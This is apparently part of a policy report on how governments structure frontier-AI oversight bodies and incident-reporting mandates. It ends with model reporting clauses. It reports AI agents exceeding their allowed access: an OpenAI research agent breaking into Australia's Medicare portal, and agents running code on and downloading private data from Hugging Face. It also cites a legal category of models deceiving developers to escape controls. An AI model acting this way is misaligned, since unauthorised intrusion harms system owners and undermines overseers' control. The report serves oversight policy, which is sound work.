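A secretariat based in a ministry can use that ministry's experts, buildings and budget, but it depends on the ministry's survival. Britain's science and technology department, which had housed AISI, lasted only three years. According to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, Burnham merged most of it into the business department in July 2026 and gave its work on online harms to the culture department. AISI moved to the Prime Minister's office around the same time.

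That move is useful for comparison because it changed AISI's location but not the kind of researchers it had. The new location may have helped AISI's November letter reach the Prime Minister, but AISI already had a link to Downing Street before the move, and the models had become more alarming.

The drawback is that the Prime Minister has some control over who else reads AISI's warnings. He asked the institute to publish this one, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

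Staff at the American testing centre have also moved closer to the White House, and now report informally to one of its offices. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. The centre had already stopped publishing, on orders from White House officials, before the new arrangement began, so the arrangement was not the cause.

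The White House can also start a group and leave the work to departments. Its Domestic Policy Council set up and led the Rental Policy Working Group, in which three departments found that they were all inspecting the same subsidised housing. They shared inspections under a pilot programme, which by the group's count avoided 120 duplicate visits across six states in 2013. By then, the housing department was continuing the work with its two partners. This suggests that a head of government's office can bring departments together without running the secretariat permanently.

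#### A separate staff

The homelessness council was the only group in GAO's study with its own budget from Congress and full-time staff. Member agencies appoint its executive director, who reports to the chair. Under this arrangement, the staff's jobs don't depend on one ministry, and the council has met more often than the four times a year the law requires.

The other three groups had no separate budget. Their members did the work as part of their normal jobs, and GAO considered those groups successful as well. The Reentry Council partly compensated for this through staff appraisals, in which officials who worked with the council could get a satisfactory rating only if they collaborated with it. Some kinds of joint work therefore do not need a separate staff.

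Handling warnings from AI developers, unlike writing a joint plan, requires someone to read each report when it arrives and telephone the right agency. The closest evidence comes from Team Telecom. The FCC revoked licences more often after the Justice Department created a monitoring team. Those staff worked inside a member department, so the case supports having staff with time for the job more than having a separate office.

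Policy Exchange, a British think tank, proposed a fully separate body in 2025. City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* describes its plan for an Office for Superintelligence modelled on Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility. The office would advise public bodies and audit the government's preparedness for AI. Kanishka Narayan endorsed the report as a backbench MP. He is now AI minister in a government that put AISI under the Prime Minister instead. A separate watchdog could criticise ministers more freely but might learn less from them. The analogy with a fiscal watchdog only partly fits, because a fiscal watchdog works mostly with government accounts and does not need companies to show it their unreleased products.

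### Security seats and secret findings

Security agencies know who might misuse a model and have places to test it safely. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. Developers would probably be more reluctant to share models without safeguards if the testers could not protect them from theft.

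If testers use even one classified fact to interpret a result, they may have to classify the result too. People who need it, such as the engineers who run water plants, may then be unable to read it. NIST's slides from March 2026 list sharing findings with partners in the national security community as one of the taskforce's goals, but they list no equivalent goal for infrastructure operators.

The June 2026 executive order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's involvement but wanted CAISI to publish as much as possible. He pointed to its research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

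CAISI's history suggests that the security seats alone did not cause the secrecy. The NSA and CISA belonged to TRAINS from November 2024, and CAISI kept publishing assessments until June 2026. It stopped when White House officials told it to, after the order had given the NSA more control. Membership had changed little, but different people now decided whether CAISI published. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

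One weakness of this comparison is that the models also changed. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, and an assessment of a model that can find thousands of software flaws is more useful to an attacker than assessments of earlier models were. Officials might therefore have tightened the rules that summer regardless of who sat on the taskforce. Some findings also still became public. In August, Khanna (2026), a letter from a House Democrat to the Commerce Department, quoted a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AISI, which found that the guardrails of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

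The Cyber Safety Review Board is the best evidence that a body can include members from security agencies and still inform the public. NSA and FBI officials took part in its closed discussions, yet it published a detailed account of the Microsoft intrusion.

An AI body could do the same by writing two versions of each finding. The public or restricted version would list the controllers that plant operators should replace, and the classified version would explain how officials know that a foreign group wants to attack the plants. This will not always work, because a very specific warning can reveal its source if it contains a fact that few people could have known. The body would also need a rule about who approves the public or restricted version. If a security agency has the final say, it will tend towards caution, because it is more likely to be blamed for a leak than for failing to issue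 a warning.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Publication would not solve this problem. A body led by intelligence and defence officials may produce excellent work on cyberattacks and never discuss discrimination. The Super Intelligence Force includes the FTC chair as a counterweight, but its report isn't due until February, so it is too early to judge whether his presence makes a difference.

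### How to include civil society

Consultation is the easiest way to include outsiders, and it can influence a body's decisions. All the members of the US homelessness council are federal agencies, but before writing its 2010 national plan, the council heard from more than 750 local leaders at regional forums, from consumer advisory boards and from thousands of people who sent written comments. Participants told GAO that this shaped the plan's priorities, although they were the officials who ran the consultation and had an interest in saying so.

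Consultation also works better for homelessness policy than for frontier AI. People who run shelters know things that officials in Washington don't, and can share them without seeing government papers. A privacy group can describe its general concerns about AI, but it cannot comment on an unreleased model or on a reporting system that officials have not described to it.

A separate forum gives outsiders regular meetings and a recognised spokesperson, such as the digital-rights advocate who co-chairs the EU's advisory forum. But the forum's members have no right to see developers' confidential documents, and the forum is too new for there to be much evidence of whether its advice changes anything.

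Individual experts bound by confidentiality can get closer to the evidence. The EU's scientific panel suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the office used them. Private experts on the Cyber Safety Review Board worked alongside intelligence officials and signed a report that blamed Microsoft. These are the best-documented contributions by outsiders to any of the bodies in the table. However, the confidentiality declarations signed by the EU's experts would not entitle them to see intelligence.

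Experts cannot replace civil-society members. They represent only themselves, and the secrecy rules that let them see the evidence also bar them from telling the public what they learn. An expert in model evaluation may also notice a badly designed test but miss a threat to users' privacy.

A full seat would let a consumer or rights organisation see papers before officials made up their minds. A land-management partnership in the southeastern United States, described by GAO, offers a parallel. Officials from the Environmental Protection Agency saw controlled burning as air pollution, while the departments that managed the land saw it as necessary upkeep. Meeting in person led the land managers to adopt less harmful methods and the environmental officials to accept that fire was useful. The parallel is distant because the participants were all officials and nothing they discussed was secret.

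None of the bodies in the table gives a consumer or civil-liberties organisation full membership alongside intelligence or defence agencies, so there is no evidence from practice for or against such a seat. Britain came closest in 2023, when the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce included the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard and the director of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. There is no public record of what difference she made. The EU's advisory forum includes rights groups alongside ENISA, a cyber-security agency.

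The usual objections to civil-society seats are that outsiders might leak secrets and that no single organisation represents the public. Clearance reduces the risk of leaks, and company experts on the Cyber Safety Review Board handled sensitive material, so working outside government is not in itself a reason to exclude someone. Representation is a harder problem, because a privacy group and a group for fraud victims could want opposite things from a rule on monitoring users. Whichever got the seat would see the confidential papers, while the other would have to rely on consultation. A government could rotate the seat among organisations, though each new member would need clearance and time to learn the subject. It could also let the organisations elect their representative, as members of the EU's forum elect their co-chairs.

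## Mandates and information rules compared: what makes reports arrive and get used

Even a body with the right members can only act on what it hears about. In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into outside computer systems without permission. Companies and governments took from days to months to find out and tell others.

### The incidents and their dates

| Developer and system | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to government | Public disclosure | Days between |
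|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September (23 September in the US) | 54 to discovery, 29 more to notice, 14 more to disclosure |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; no date found for OpenAI | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 9 to discovery, 1 more to OpenAI's disclosure |
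| Anthropic: three outside organisations | During tests that began in April | No date found | No date found | 30 July | About three months or more from the first tests to disclosure |
| Google DeepMind: system not identified | No date found | No date found | No date found | By October, when an EU official mentioned it | Unknown |

The Medicare dates are the most reliable. They come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges the events into a timeline. Accounts of the incident differ by a day because the agent got in early in the morning, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public while in New York.

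Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agent it was. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the attack, and on 19 July it identified a break-in on its own side. OpenAI realised that this was the same incident only when the two companies spoke again on 20 July.

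By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An office that received reports from both companies might have connected them, but this would have saved a day at most, because OpenAI had nothing to report until 19 July. The agents seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

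In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) described how it was notifying the owners of other services its models had used, but did not mention notifying any government. It must have told the EU's AI Office at some point, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents.

Much less is known about the other developers. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions Anthropic's July disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates it to 30 July and traces the tests back to April. Meta has made a similar admission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For Google, the only evidence is a remark by Virkkunen. Because dates are missing, outsiders cannot check whether these companies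 were slow.

### How the Medicare warning travelled

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team found this only later, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 28 July the company had written that its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, because the Medicare agent apparently reached no personal records, but developers evidently cannot describe the full extent of such incidents in their first statements.

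At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cyber-security tips from the public. The agency's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox in a "daily sweep" and first saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

After the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September, the agency confirmed the weakness, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence, and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. That day, a minister's adviser had asked whether anyone had contacted the institute, and suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised".

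The agency's security chief explained that his team had concentrated on checking and fixing the weakness. That was a sensible priority for Services Australia, which rated the incident "low" impact because it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The rating was probably right for the agency's own purposes but wrong as a guide to who else should know, because the important fact for people who oversee AI developers was that an agent with a harmless research task had broken into a government system. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Albanese calling the situation "obviously unacceptable" a few days later.

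Officials also worried that OpenAI would publish first. On 18 September the security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose the breach unless both sides consented. Such an agreement is reasonable while attackers can still use a weakness, but by then the portal had been offline for three days.

Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, later said that companies should report incidents promptly, completely and to the right place, and that OpenAI had not done so. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report, relays this from the Australian broadcaster ABC. The documents support his complaints that the report was late and sent to the wrong place. They give less support to his complaint that it was incomplete, since the email described what the model had and had not accessed and offered a briefing with supporting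 evidence.

According to the same report, government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation and pass it in early 2027.

### Four reporting rules applied to the Medicare case

Other jurisdictions have reporting rules or are preparing them. To see what each set of rules would have required, suppose that OpenAI learned of the incident on 12 August.

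| Rule | Would it apply? | When the clock starts | Deadline in this case | Who would receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days: 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect in 2027 | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours: 15 August | New York State |
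| EU code of practice | Doubtful | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days for a serious cyber breach: 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
| British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No, it covers operators and their suppliers | When the operator becomes aware of the incident | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 | The sector's regulator and the NCSC, the national cyber agency |

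California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare case, and the agent got around the portal's restrictions, not OpenAI's monitoring.

The state's view of the Hugging Face attack makes a report on the Medicare access even less likely. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state still considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold, so it would be strange for the Medicare access to count.

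SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting it into practice, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety measures but gives government ways to verify their claims. The guide concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Its contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports, so they know the system well but have a stake in it.

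New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. But New York modelled its law on SB 53, so a similar incident next year might also fall below the reporting threshold, in which case the deadline would not apply.

The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber-security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Reading files on a statistics portal might be a breach but not a serious one. OpenAI could also argue that the agent was an internal system and the victim was outside the EU.

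Britain's bill puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident. Services Australia apparently did not know of the access until OpenAI's email, so the same rule in Australia could not have produced an earlier warning from the victim. It might still have sped up the report to the cyber agency. If awareness began when staff read the email on 11 September, the agency would have heard by 12 September rather than the 15th. It is uncertain whether the bill would apply to a British equivalent of the portal, because ministers are still reviewing whether it should cover government services.

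None of the four rules would have required anyone to tell Services Australia. The American state laws and the EU code require reports to go to the authorities that oversee the developer, while under the British bill reporting starts with the victim. Agents can reach computers anywhere, so reports will often go to a different country from the one that needs them.

### Which events a developer should report

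OpenAI itself has proposed a lower threshold. According to Engadget, the company wants California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This rule would probably have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. However, the proposal as reported only requires monitoring, so a company could comply without telling anyone what it found.

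A clearer reporting trigger would be access to someone else's system without permission, whether or not it does harm. Staff can usually confirm such access sooner than they can establish the damage. The trigger should also apply during tests, which would avoid the argument over whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents before a model goes on sale.

A low threshold could bury the important reports. For example, an agent that looks at a web page its owner forgot to protect has arguably accessed it without permission. Ziosi and colleagues point out that California will have to decide how to sort incident reports. A lower threshold would give its office more of them. A short form for minor cases would help, as long as the receiving office decides which cases are minor. In the Medicare case, an official who knew about the Hugging Face attack might have taken a "low impact" incident more seriously.

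A trigger based on access would still not cover the water-plant case, because no agent has entered anyone's system. None of the four rules clearly requires reporting it either. The mandate would need a separate duty to report dangerous test results, tied to a list of capabilities.

### Deadlines and when they begin

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the Medicare access. The company took up to 54 days to notice the access and at least 29 more to send the email. If it found the access on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the warning forward by only 26 days, and Services Australia would still have waited 57 days.

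A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that reviews its agents' past activity will find incidents it must report, while a less careful rival will not. A duty to monitor removes part of the rival's advantage, and OpenAI's proposal would help most here.

The wording of a reporting rule also affects when reports arrive. New York's deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, and a cautious legal department could delay that determination. A pending US rule for critical infrastructure would give a company 72 hours from when it "reasonably believes" an incident has happened. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. It covers attacks on a company rather than by its models, but its wording would suit AI well. Companies would also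 have to send further reports as they learned more, so they could submit the first one before they fully understood the incident.

In September, according to a news report that an Australian official quoted in an email, OpenAI promised to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. The promises are useful, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. Team Telecom's 120-day limit had the same weakness, since the committee's chair decides when an application is complete.

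Most proposals set a deadline only for the developer. The Australian government took five days to get the warning from a public inbox to its cyber intelligence agency, and another four to get it to the AI institute. A mandate can set deadlines for agencies too. Team Telecom's order gives the intelligence director 30 days to deliver a threat assessment, though an AI incident would need a deadline of hours or days.

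### Records a company has not offered

A report contains what the sender knows and is willing to share. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis of the hack from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. It asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many key events happened that week, but according to the headline of Axios' report, OpenAI saw warning signs weeks earlier, which would fall outside the reviewers' dates.

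The two organisations still produced 91 pages, much more than the public usually gets after a security failure. OpenAI may have limited the dates so they could finish quickly. A government investigator with the power to demand documents could have asked about the earlier signs without the company's agreement.

The Medicare case shows what a victim can learn without such a power. Staff at Services Australia checked their own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI's email had left out. They could see what reached their server, but OpenAI held the records of the agent's instructions and its other activity. OpenAI had offered supporting evidence, so a legal demand might have added little. The power would matter more with a company that sent only a two-line email.

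In Japan, some companies ignored the government's voluntary surveys. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, could require more information when OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little. This power, like the subpoenas in Senator Markey's bill, works only if companies have to keep their records.

### Does protection from lawsuits produce reports?

Industry groups often argue that companies would share more if sharing carried less legal risk. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a partial test of this claim. It protects companies from liability when they share data on cyber threats with the government or each other. Sharing under the act is voluntary, according to the federal inspectors general's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*.

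In 2016 the US cyber agency CISA opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which participants exchange technical signs of an attack. The Homeland Security inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared by 93% (The Record, *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*). The inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for more years.

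| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The Act was in force throughout these years, so its liability protection was not enough to keep participants. Fear of lawsuits also does not explain the fall very well. Federal agencies have little reason to worry about being sued for sharing threat data, yet the number taking part fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, the same proportion as for other participants.

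The inspector general attributed part of the decline to the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. CISA had also paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation found the system only through its own research. But the number of participants had already halved in 2021, so the pause cannot explain the largest drop.

The number of indicators collapsed because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a cyber-security platform that supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so a voluntary scheme for them would be just as vulnerable to a single company leaving.

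Volume is a poor measure of usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information, even while participation was growing. SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, noted that the 2024 criticism relied on two data points, one of them the fall in participation and sharing between 2020 and 2022. The longer series shows that participation stayed low afterwards, but it doesn't measure whether the system prevented any attacks. Of the 135 participants the inspector general approached, ten gave feedback, which is too few to settle the matter, although those his staff interviewed found the system useful.

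The figures also cover only one channel, and some companies may have moved to other ways of sharing that the Act allows, including sharing directly with each other. The evidence therefore shows that legal protection does not guarantee participation, but it does not show that companies would share as much without that protection.

Congress let the Act lapse briefly during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026. These lapses could have provided a better test, but we found no figures on whether companies shared less in those weeks. The current extension runs through 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

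The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill would also add a definition of AI and require the government to keep the ability to share threat indicators in real time. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

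A lapse could affect Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws. In a July letter, industry associations wrote that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The associations are not neutral, since they want those protections for their members. But the claim is plausible, because companies would otherwise be sending the government details of flaws in their own products unprotected.

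For AI developers, the Act protects the sharing of threat information, but probably not the conduct that the information reveals. A developer might safely tell Homeland Security about a weakness its agent had found and still be sued by the organisation the agent broke into. The EU's aviation rules look like a better model because they also protect those who report. That protection should have limits, or a reckless company could escape all consequences by filing a report.

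### Passing reports on and answering the sender

An information gateway gives officials the legal power to forward a report, and it can also spare companies from sending the same report twice. The pending US infrastructure rule exempts companies that have already reported to another federal agency, but only if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Companies will therefore press agencies to write such agreements.

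Agencies may fail to share information even when a legal gateway allows it. The federal agency that left Automated Indicator Sharing was free to share but did not trust the technical connection. In the Medicare case, no legal obstacle between Services Australia and the AI institute appears in the timeline, but no one had listed the institute as a recipient. A mandate can easily prevent this kind of omission by naming recipients in advance.

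The list has to include foreign governments. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but that does not help a victim in Canberra. The EU's confidentiality rules allow the AI Office to share warnings more widely but do not require it to. If a US federal office had received OpenAI's report in August, it could have warned the Australian Signals Directorate through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and the warning would not have depended on a public inbox.

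If the rules name every possible recipient, a report may go to twenty agencies and is more likely to leak. It would be enough to send the full report to a cyber agency and a testing institute, and a short warning to the affected organisation. The warning needs to identify the weakness but can leave out the developer's trade secrets.

Reporting systems also need to respond to the people who use them. The Record notes that participants in another CISA partnership with industry complained anonymously that it was slow to act on their tips and had too few technical experts.

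A simple acknowledgement can speed up the response to a report. If OpenAI had expected a reply from Services Australia within a few hours, it would have known to telephone when none came on 10 September. The first contact from an Australian agency in the timeline is on 16 September, when the signals directorate approached OpenAI's local team. A later reply should explain what the government did, so that the developer knows whether to send further evidence. The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting protocols could include both replies with little extra work.

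### Model clauses for a mandate

The following clauses are written for a national body that oversees frontier AI developers. The time limits are judgements based on the cases above, since no government has tested them for AI incidents. A body without a law behind it could adopt clauses 5, 6 and 9 immediately, because they bind only the government.

| Clause | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers shall monitor their AI agents during training, testing and internal use, and keep the records for two years. | OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare access. |
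| 2. Developers shall report any access by their models to another party's system without permission, whether or not it causes harm and whether or not the model is on sale. | California considered the Hugging Face attack below its threshold, and lawyers dispute whether EU rules cover tests. |
| 3. Developers shall report, before release, any test in which a model shows a capability on the body's published list. | No rule clearly covers the water-plant case. |
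| 4. Developers shall send a first report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that a reportable event has occurred, and update it as they learn more. | OpenAI's email came at least 29 days after it knew. |
| 5. The secretariat shall staff one reporting point at all hours and acknowledge each report within four hours. | A warning lay unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. |
| 6. The secretariat shall, within 24 hours, send each report to the cyber agency and the testing institute, and a warning to any affected organisation, including those abroad, whatever impact rating the first recipient gives it. | Australia's AI institute heard after nine days, and the four rules above would not have warned Services Australia. |
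| 7. The body may require a developer's records and decide which dates an investigation covers. | OpenAI limited its outside reviewers to one week. |
| 8. Authorities shall not use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the developer that sent it, except in cases of intent or recklessness. | The 2015 Act protects sharing but probably not the conduct that a report reveals. |
| 9. Within 30 days, the body shall tell the sender what it did with the report, or why it did nothing. | Companies complained that CISA acted slowly on their tips. |

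Under clause 8, authorities could still investigate an incident and find their own evidence, and victims could still claim compensation, which seems fair when an agent has damaged their systems. A developer's lawyers would therefore still worry about legal risk, but clause 4 would leave them less room to advise silence.

Clause 6 depends most on the country where the developer is based. Australia could require reports from companies that sell AI there, but its officials would find it hard to monitor an internal agent in California or inspect test records. They would depend on an American office to forward any warning, and no US federal law yet requires a developer to report to that office.
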